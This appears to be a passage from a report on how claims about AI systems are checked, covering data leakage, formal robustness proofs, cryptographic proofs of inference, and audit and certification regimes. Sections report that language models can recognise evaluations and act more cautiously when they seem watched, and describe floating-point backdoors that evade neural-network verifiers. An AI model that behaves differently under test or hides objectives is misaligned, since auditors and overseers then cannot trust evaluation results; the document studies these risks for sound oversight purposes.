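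Switching off randomness brings the measured variance to zero but may not improve the result. A team that fixes its random seed and reports 86% will get 86% every time, which hides the fact that other seeds would have given 84% or 85%. *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (2019) makes this point about machine learning research, where a perfectly reproducible method can produce an unreliable finding. The paper recommends that researchers account for the important sources of variation rather than settle for getting identical numbers again.

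The lender's refusal in the first section was this kind of error, because every rerun used the same misread income.

### Data leakage

Data leakage is a common source of such bias in machine-learning research. Researchers normally train a model on some cases and test it on others it has not seen. Leakage occurs when information from the test cases gets into training, or when the model receives information it would not have in real use. The model then scores better in the test than it will in practice.

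In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulated 50 people in two equal groups, with 5,000 random measurements for each person. The measurements contained no information about the groups, so any method should be wrong half the time. They kept only the 100 measurements that best matched the groups across all 50 people. Then they tested a simple classifier in the usual way, by setting some people aside, training on the rest and predicting the groups of those set aside. The average error across the simulations was 3%.

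The mistake was to pick the measurements before setting anyone aside for testing. With 5,000 random measurements, some will match the groups by luck, and the data from the people in the test helped determine which ones were picked. If the researcher picks the 100 measurements again each time, using only the people in the training portion, the error returns to about 50%.

Anyone who reruns the flawed analysis with the same data gets the same excellent result. Someone who draws new random numbers and follows the same procedure also gets an error near 3%. Repeating the procedure on a new dataset therefore doesn't expose the flaw, but testing the finished classifier on people whose data weren't used to choose the measurements does.

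In a 2023 paper in *Patterns*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, compiled reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields, including medicine and political science. By 2024, the running list on their website had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. Reviewers in each field had already found these errors, so the list shows that leakage is widespread but not what share of all papers it affects.

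They distinguish eight types of leakage. Some arise because researchers don't properly separate the training and test cases, or because the same case appears in both. In others, an input gives away the answer. A model that predicts high blood pressure from a patient's records will look accurate if the records list drugs for high blood pressure. Independent teams could all make that mistake with different patients and different code, and their matching results would look like successful replication. In the remaining types, the test cases differ from those on which people will use the model, for instance when researchers train on data from after the events they claim to predict.

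Kapoor and Narayanan examined one subject in detail, the prediction of civil wars. Of the 12 papers they checked, four claimed that complex machine learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which passed information between the two. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. Rerunning the original code unchanged would not have revealed this, since the errors were in the code.

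They propose that researchers fill in a form with each paper, explaining why each type of leakage is absent. Researchers can still give wrong answers, but the form gives readers specific statements to check.

### What a rerun can catch

Kapoor and Narayanan could find and correct the errors in the civil war papers because the code and data were available. Without that access, a reader who suspected leakage could only have pointed out that the results looked too good. A reproducible result is probably most valuable because it lets other people examine the analysis, change one step and see what happens to the conclusion.

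Rerunning also catches some faults directly. If a paper reports 90% but its own code and data give 81%, and hardware doesn't explain the gap, then someone copied a number wrongly, left out a step or made the figure up. On a 30-problem test like the one Yuan and colleagues used, rounding alone could cause a nine-point difference between two machines, but on thousands of cases a gap that large would need another explanation.

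Rerunning an experiment with different random seeds can expose a lucky result. A team that tries 20 seeds and publishes the best one may report an improvement that disappears when someone else averages the results from 20 new seeds. Rerunning the published seed would only reproduce the lucky result.

Exact repeatability also makes other checks easier, such as changing an applicant's postcode to see whether it affected a refusal. If the model always gives the same decision for the same application, a single changed decision shows that the postcode matters. If its decision sometimes changes for the same application, as Claude Opus 5's did once in Han's 960 runs, an engineer needs to run both versions many times and compare how often the model refuses each.

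## Mathematical guarantees about a model

Rerunning a loan application with a different postcode shows what the model does with that postcode. A mathematical proof can cover every change of a given kind, including untested ones, so it can support a claim that no such change has a particular effect, which testing cannot. The formal guarantee it provides has three parts: the property, the assumptions under which it holds, and the object that has it.

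For example, a guarantee might state that a model will give the same diagnosis for any X-ray that differs from a particular patient's by less than a stated amount. The property is the unchanged diagnosis. One assumption is that the new X-ray is that close to the old one. The object is usually an idealised version of the model that does exact arithmetic, not the program in the hospital. A company that advertises a model as "proven safe" has not stated the property, the assumptions or the object.

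### Small changes to the input

The X-ray example describes local robustness, the property that researchers most often try to prove. An attacker can often alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a classifier gives a different answer. A classifier $f$ is locally robust at an input $x$ if no change smaller than a set size $\epsilon$ can do this:

$$\|x' - x\| < \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

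The bars stand for a distance, and the researcher chooses how to measure it. One common measure limits how much any single pixel may change. Another, ordinary straight-line distance, allows a large change to one pixel or small changes to many.

The property is local because it concerns one input, so a guarantee for one patient's X-ray does not extend to the next patient's. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), working at an aviation company, wrote in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that a certifiable system would need to be robust at every possible input. An image classifier that gives more than one answer cannot meet this requirement literally, because somewhere between two images that it classifies differently there must be a point where a tiny change alters the answer.

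### A guarantee from random noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a way to guarantee local robustness without analysing the network. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the network.

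Let $\sigma$ be the amount of noise, $p_A$ the probability that the network gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within a straight-line distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28.

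Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the network answers "pneumonia" for 90% of the noisy copies of an X-ray and "healthy" for the other 10%. Then

$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64.$$

If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could reach this distance by changing one pixel by 0.64, or 100 pixels by 0.064 each. No change below this distance can make "healthy" the most common answer.

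The proof considers the worst network that fits the observed probabilities. When an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The network that loses the most votes turns out to be one whose boundary between the two answers is a flat surface at right angles to the move. For that network, the share of votes for "pneumonia" falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

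In the example, the share of the votes is 61% after a move of 0.5 and falls to 50% at 0.64. Every other network with the same probabilities keeps at least as large a share. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer move, some network with the same probabilities changes its answer.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a real network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and replaced $p_A$ with a deliberately low estimate, so that the program has at most a one in a thousand chance of reporting too large a radius.

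### Wrong answers with the same guarantee

If the patient in the example is healthy but the network still classifies 90% of the noisy copies as pneumonia, the guaranteed radius is still 0.64, because the formula does not use the true diagnosis. The guarantee is still valid, but it proves that small changes to the X-ray will not correct the wrong diagnosis.

Researchers deal with this by testing the classifier on images whose correct labels they know and counting only the answers that are both correct and robust within the chosen radius. They call the resulting share "certified accuracy", although no outside body certifies the result. This measure combines a proof of robustness for each counted image with an ordinary test of correctness.

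The table shows this share on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The 2019 figures are from Cohen and colleagues, who chose the best noise level for each radius. The others come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), in which Sun, Mao and Vechev tested a 2023 method that uses an image-generating model to remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it.

| Guaranteed radius | 2019 | Newer method, noise 0.5 | Newer method, noise 1.0 |
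|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 37.4% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% | 24.0% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. The zero in the table reflects a limit of the method, not the network. With 10,000 copies per image and a noise level of 0.5, the formula can give a radius of at most about 1.6, even if the network gives the same answer for every copy.

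### How large a model can be

Smoothing works with large networks because it only needs to run them. The classifier and denoiser in the newer method together have 857 million parameters. Tools that analyse the network itself can give guarantees that don't depend on chance, but in the worst case the time they need grows exponentially with the network's size.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition among seven of these tools. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool could report that the property holds, produce a counterexample, or return no answer. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

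The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, and some of its verification problems allowed only a single pixel to change, which is much easier to analyse than a change to the whole image. The vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, had at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers used fewer layers to make verification feasible, and the networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Qwen3-235B, the open-weight language model from the previous section, is about three million times larger than the largest of these transformers.

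Gross and colleagues showed that explaining how a network works can shorten a proof about it, but their compact proofs method, too, has given useful guarantees only for very small transformers or single layers.

### When the running program differs from the proof

Most verification tools prove properties of a network that computes with exact numbers, but real networks round their results, which can also make reruns differ. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can use this rounding to break a guarantee.

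Researchers dimmed an image until a tool only just verified the network as robust at that image. Within the distance verified as safe, they found a second image that the network barely classified correctly, then made random changes of less than a millionth until rounding errors made the network misclassify it. They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of running the network, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. This shows that guarantees can fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the brightness to put each image right at the edge of what the tool would accept.

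Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and built networks that behave differently on different computers. Their simplest trick uses the sum

$$16{,}777{,}216 + 1 - 16{,}777{,}216.$$

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it down to 16,777,216. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1. Researchers added this calculation to a network that reads handwritten digits and used the result to switch the network's behaviour. One version was right 98.11% of the time with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers.

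The researchers tested ten combinations of verification tool and computer setup, and none reliably detected this backdoor. Three other backdoors depended on the order in which numbers were added. With one of them, the network was right 98.11% of the time when a graphics processor handled ten images together and 0.11% of the time when it handled them one at a time. All the tools detected that one, but none reliably detected the hardest, which the researchers could not trigger in any of the eight environments they tried.

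Verifying the network in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still round when deployed. Szász and colleagues suggest verifying it for one specified environment, with a known precision and a fixed order of operations. Software that always adds in the same order, like the Thinking Machines Lab routines in the previous section, would make this easier. The problem matters most to someone who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier, since an honest developer is unlikely to build such a switch by accident.

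### When the proof is about something else

Engineers sometimes replace a system with a simpler one so that they can verify it. One set of problems in the 2025 competition came from software that uses neural networks to find records in a database. In the original design, a first network chooses which of several others to use. The verification tools could not easily handle this, so the designers trained one larger network instead. A proof about the larger network does not apply to the original system.

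The property can also be a poor substitute for the one people want. Researchers prove robustness to small pixel changes largely because they can specify it formally. Fog changes nearly every pixel of a photograph, probably by far more than any radius in the table above, while leaving a road sign legible. A pilot wants a detection system that performs well in any weather, and Gariel and colleagues note that this is difficult or impossible to specify formally.

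Even smoothing guarantees slightly less than it seems to, because the program gives no answer when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can often force this with a change just inside the guaranteed radius. The guarantee only rules out a different answer, and a missing answer could be just as harmful in a system that controls a car's brakes.

Conventional software offers better evidence of how proofs fail in practice, because engineers have used verified programs for longer. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that coordinate several computers, each with a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. A few were in the specifications, so the proofs were valid but did not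 establish the behavior the developers intended.

### When an assumption fails

Most of the other bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the code connecting the verified part to the operating system, disk and network. The proofs relied on false assumptions about how this code behaved.

The proofs in this study worked as intended. They eliminated one class of errors and narrowed down where the remaining ones could be, although the study is often read as a case against verification. The researchers used this information to build a testing tool for the points where verified and unverified code meet, and it could find 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

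A mathematical guarantee about a neural network depends on assumptions that may not hold in practice. A proof of local robustness assumes that an attacker changes the input by no more than a set amount, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign need not stay within that limit. The proof also applies to only one set of weights. If the developer retrains the model, the guarantee lapses until someone runs the verification again, even if the new model behaves almost identically. A user who sees only the product's name may not know that the model has changed.

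### Proving which model produced an output

Cryptography can provide a much narrower guarantee for much larger models, namely that a particular model produced a particular output. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the company to one set of weights without revealing them. With each output, it supplies a proof that running those weights on the given input produces that output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or rerunning the model, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can feasibly forge one.

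Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported a method that took just under 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes.

A bank could support a claim that it uses the same credit model for every applicant by giving each applicant a proof to check against the same published commitment. An auditor could also record the commitment of the model it tested, so that customers could tell whether the bank had since switched models. This would solve part of the problem from the previous section, where a bank that had updated its model could no longer show how it had reached an old decision.

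The proof does not show that the model is accurate, how the company trained it, or whether the input was true. The lender that misread a monthly income of 4,000 as an annual one could still supply a valid proof of its refusal. The proof also does not show that the company ran the model only once. Unless the rules fix the prompt and the random seed in advance, the company could try several prompts and prove only the run that gave the answer it wanted. A person may still overrule or ignore the proven output.

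### Explanations with guarantees

Verification tools can also check explanations. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) defines a sufficient explanation as a set of inputs that, when held fixed, guarantees the same output however the other inputs change within an allowed range.

The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that receives the inputs 0, 1 and 1 and chooses class 2, which scores 46 against 15 for class 1. To test whether the second and third inputs are enough to guarantee that choice, the example holds both at 1 and lets the first take any value from 0 to 1. One unit in the middle of the network adds twice the first input, twice the second and the third, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Calculating such ranges through to the output gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. Class 2's lowest possible score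 is higher than class 1's highest, so the network chooses class 2 for any first input from 0 to 1.

The full set of inputs is always a sufficient explanation, so a guarantee of sufficiency is of little use unless the explanation contains few inputs. The usual method starts with every input and tries to remove them one at a time, which requires a separate proof for each. Bassan and colleagues save time by merging similar units to form a smaller network, built so that any explanation sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

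The tools often run out of time on larger networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes a handwritten digit for which the standard method had to keep every pixel it could not prove irrelevant, leaving so many that the explanation was useless. The paper's alternative separates the pixels that can change the answer from those whose effect the tool could not determine, so the reader can at least see where the proof is incomplete.

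Some wrong answers are also worse than others. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the user name one dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. The method looks for the pixels most likely to cause that mistake and proves that limited changes to a set of them cannot make the speed limit score higher than the stop sign. Focusing on one mistake is a sensible use of scarce computing time, but the basic guarantee covers only that pair of signs, so the same changes could still make the model read the stop sign as a "no passing" sign.

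These explanations are more reliable than the attributions that Bilodeau and colleagues criticised, because each is the answer to a precisely defined question about the model. They are faithful in a limited sense and can still explain a wrong decision. In the lender's system, for example, the figure of 4,000 in the income field is a sufficient explanation of the refusal.

### The programme for guaranteed safe AI

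Some researchers want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, not only about its outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may establish only a limit on the probability of harm, rather than rule harm out.

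Their case rests on the limits of testing, which matter most when a single untested situation could lead to a catastrophe. The programme also doesn't require understanding how a huge network works internally. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that a powerful AI could write a program together with a proof that it is safe. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a short, simple program can check it, so people would not have to trust the AI that wrote it.

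One problem in Kaulen and colleagues' competition is a small version of this idea. A network predicts settings for an electricity grid, and the tools have to prove that those settings never break the limits on voltage and power flow by more than a fixed tolerance. This is possible because engineers know the equations that govern a grid, but the problem's designers admit that the changes in demand they allow don't exactly match physical laws.

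Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the main objection, which is that a proof is about symbols, and somebody has to establish that the symbols match the world. For the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered pathogen, nobody has a model of human biology and behaviour detailed enough to support a strong guarantee. Even with such a model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use it.

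Supporters can reply that a world model need not be exact. It can allow for a wide range of possibilities, and an operator can watch for events outside that range and switch to a simpler, safer controller when one occurs. This works for a power grid, where operators can measure the voltage and return to a safe setting. The argument is much less convincing for an AI system that advises millions of people, because the harm might not be visible for months and there may be no obvious way to undo it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which systems have a good enough world model.

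Dickson also doubted that AI would help enough with verification in time, a doubt that now looks misplaced for writing proofs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs, and on 27% in Lean, which mathematicians use to check proofs. Those models are now a year old. Sun and colleagues have since used a tool called Paper Formalizer to translate every proof in their smoothing paper into Lean, so that a computer can check each step.

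Progress on world models and safety specifications is harder to find. The vericoding tasks came with their specifications already written.

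## Certification by auditors and authorities

In certification, an outside body states that a product, process or organisation meets set requirements. The conclusions a buyer can draw from a certificate depend on what that body examined, which requirements it applied, who paid it, and what has changed since. If the body examined the company but not the model, the certificate can remain valid through several models, whereas a formal guarantee lapses when the developer retrains the model.

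### Organisations, products and versions

Many AI companies hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers a company's management system, meaning its policies, the people responsible for them, and its procedures for assessing risks and correcting problems. Auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records to check whether the company follows those procedures. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025 and has since replaced the models it was selling then. Replacing them did not invalidate the certificate, because the auditors had not certified the models.

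A product certificate covers a type of product, such as a heart monitor. The certifier examines the design and often tests samples. A certificate for a single model version would be narrower, identifying the weights, settings and safeguards and listing the tests that this combination passed. Language models change too often for such certificates to be common, but some schemes come close. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, mentions AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents whose testers repeat their technical tests every quarter.

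The lender that misread a monthly income as an annual one could probably get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The auditor would ask whether the lender has a procedure for checking data quality, and the lender could have a good one without anybody noticing the ambiguous income box on the form. A product certifier might notice it by asking real applicants to fill in the form, but not by entering test applications with correct annual incomes, however many versions of the model it tested.

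### Checking the certifier

Conformity assessment is the general term for showing that something meets specified requirements. The supplier, the customer or an independent body can do the assessment, but it is called certification only when an independent body does it.

Accreditation bodies, usually one per country, examine certification bodies and attest that they are competent and impartial. Since July 2025 they have had a standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for assessing bodies that certify AI management systems. Accreditation bodies review one another, which in practice ends the regress that Yampolskiy described. Accreditation is evidence that a certifier can do the work, but not that it did a particular job well. Certifiers can also operate without accreditation, so a buyer should check whether a certifier has it.

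### Who assesses whom under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a provider to complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market. The provider then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties.

| AI system | Who assesses it | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, school admissions and most other listed uses | The provider | From 2 December 2027 |
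| Biometric uses, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it follows harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices | A notified body, as part of assessing the device | From 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | The provider, supervised by the European Commission's AI Office | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. Notified bodies will never assess most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system with a CE mark, for example, the mark will be based on the seller's own assessment. Nobody outside the company has to examine the system first, although authorities can investigate afterwards and a false declaration has legal consequences.

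The AI Office can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers still set many of the criteria. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, for example, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks it declined. She considers this defensible, but counting refusals as failures would make the same model look less capable, and a reader might mistake the difference for a technical finding. She wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where such choices arise and require developers to declare what they chose.

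### What American laws ask of auditors

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Its law, SB 315, applies to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. From 1 January 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models. The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. The penalty for failing to hire an auditor is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, or 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

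The audit clause, quoted by DLA Piper (2026), refers to the Act's section on frontier AI frameworks, so the audit is narrower than the check of compliance with the Act's obligations that Levi and colleagues describe. A framework is the developer's own published plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. The law lists the topics the plan must cover but leaves much of the content to the developer. In software terms, the audit is verification against a specification that the audited company wrote, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a plan whose thresholds were far too high.

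California passed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These organizations may take payment from the companies they assess, but not on terms that depend on the result, and no company has to use one. The companion law, AB 1405, allows only registered auditors to check compliance with the state's AI laws from January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not audit their own work, and anyone who held a relevant job at the company within the past 12 months may not take part. Their reports must describe what they did not assess and any gaps in the evidence or access they had. The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules as meeting most of these requirements. Virginia has only ordered a study of licensing, according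 to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 commits them to internal controls, outside auditors or evaluators, and a board committee that oversees the findings. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, correctly points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two signatories could therefore both meet its terms even if one's audits were much less rigorous than the other's.

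### A certified process and a dangerous product

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants for hundreds of thousands of women. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified its quality system since 1997. In March 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP was filling most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It did not test implants from the production line, although cutting open and analysing a single one could have exposed the fraud. It also did not read the company's business records, which would have shown purchases of the wrong silicone. PIP's founder told police that his staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. The quality manual, the design file and the tidy factory could not have exposed the fraud, because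 they would have looked the same if the company had been honest.

One patient sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In 2017 the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though it did have to act on signs that a device might not comply. The German courts then dismissed her claim, but a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Meanwhile, the EU changed its rules, which now require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to makers of medical devices at least once every five years and to test samples.

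AI certification is likely to have the same weakness. In *AI Certification*, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber summarise two German studies of practitioners and conclude that certifiers will rely mainly on analysing how companies build their systems. There is a good reason for this. As Fresz and colleagues explain, safety standards for electronics set a maximum probability of failure for random faults, such as a worn-out part, but prescribe working methods to prevent systematic errors. A flaw in a model is systematic, since every copy has it. Few standards limit how often a model may be wrong, although the companies in the German studies asked for such performance thresholds.

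Testing an AI product is easier than testing implants in one respect. The implant maker PIP could have given inspectors a good implant and sold bad ones, but copies of a model are identical, and a cryptographic fingerprint can prove it. But testing is still difficult because the model receives an unlimited variety of inputs and may be able to detect which are tests.

### Behaving differently under test

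Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests in the United States and Europe for years. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the engine software detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, and how long the engine had been running. The software then switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

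The certifiers had measured the emissions accurately, and repeating the test would have given the same result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. From 2017 the EU added a road test to its approval of new models.

Language models can recognise tests without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. That model is now old, and a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it.

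Some evidence suggests that models act on such cues. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer and more critically, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an auditor is less likely to notice that it has happened.

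Even small effects matter to a certifier if they are concentrated in the behaviour being certified. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies, would sample the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed, which is the equivalent of the road test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that such sampling doesn't let anyone anticipate problems. Both are right. A certifier has to test for rare and dangerous behaviour before release, because waiting for it to occur in ordinary use would be reckless, and then sample ordinary use to learn whether the earlier tests were representative. Neither method rules out an objective that a model hides both in tests and in ordinary use.

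### Changes after the assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave to the US aviation regulator assumed the system could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so the analysis covered a weaker system than the one that flew. Many of the regulator's engineers did not know about the change. The regulator certified the aircraft in 2017. Two crashes, in which the system acted on faulty sensor data, killed 346 people.

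AI systems change much more often. Retraining alone changed some of the decisions of Han's credit model, and companies often replace their language models within months. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate can last four years for uses on the Act's list and five for AI in products such as medical devices. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but changes that the provider planned and described in the first assessment don't count as one. This exemption is sensible for a device that recalibrates itself within known limits, but it works badly if the provider describes its plans so broadly that almost any update fits.

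The setting can also change while the system stays the same. The diagnostic model in an earlier example was much less accurate at a hospital with more patients over 80. A certificate that gives only the accuracy from the original test becomes misleading when that hospital buys the model.

One proposal is to certify each use of a system in a particular context, instead of the system as a whole. Fresz and colleagues describe work by Bakirtzis and others on such "dynamic certification", in which the certifier tests the system in some settings, permits it there, and revises the list of permitted settings as evidence comes in. A hospital could then check whether the list covers its kind of patient. However, someone has to keep testing for as long as the product is on sale, and the schemes described here mostly provide for one visit a year.

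### Seals that attract the wrong applicants

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified sites' privacy policies for a fee. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman compared certified sites with others, using data from a service that tested sites for spam and malicious downloads. Sites with a TRUSTe seal were roughly twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without one (about 5.4% against 2.5%).

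Edelman argues that TRUSTe's seal attracted dubious sites rather than making sites worse. In his account, honest, well-known shops had little need of the seal, while dubious sites had a lot to gain from it and TRUSTe's requirements were too lax to keep them out. Sites certified by BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter rules, were slightly more trustworthy than average. So a certificate's value depends on how much harder it is for bad applicants to get than for good ones. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission said that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly recertification in more than 1,000 instances.

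Edelman's data come from websites of twenty years ago. The same pattern may not hold where the law requires every large company to undergo an audit, as in Illinois, because companies there don't choose whether to apply. The pattern is a greater risk for voluntary schemes such as California's.

Auditors can depend on the companies they assess in less obvious ways than through fees. METR's analysis of OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. There is no sign that this influenced METR's conclusions, several of which were unwelcome to OpenAI. But few independent groups could have paid for the analysis themselves, so a company can affect how deep an investigation goes by deciding how many credits to donate.

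The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where the law requires outside auditors to measure factories' pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and remeasured some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

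### Recalls of authorised medical devices

Medicine has the longest record of official approval for AI products. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* (2025), covers 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) in 182 recall events, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

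Authorised devices can have serious faults, some of which appear quickly. This is less surprising because most devices reach the US market by being substantially equivalent to one already on sale, a route that usually doesn't require a clinical trial.

The figures do not show that AI devices are worse than others, or that authorisation fails to keep out bad ones. Comparing AI devices with others would require the recall rate of similar devices without AI, from the same years and the same sort of manufacturer. A rate of 3% for those devices would suggest that AI devices are worse, and a rate of 10% would suggest that they are better. Reuters reported in 2026 that the share of AI devices recalled early was about twice the share for all devices authorised under similar rules, but that wider group includes catheters and wheelchairs, while most AI devices read medical images. Judging whether authorisation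 keeps out bad devices would require knowing how the rejected ones would have performed, but those are not sold.

The share of early recalls is also biased upwards. Many of the 950 devices were new, and any recall by November of a device authorised in early 2024 would count as early. A fairer measure would count when recalls occurred among devices with at least five years on the market. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recall events. They may rush products to market, or their devices may have more users, who find more faults.

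### Should auditors compete for clients?

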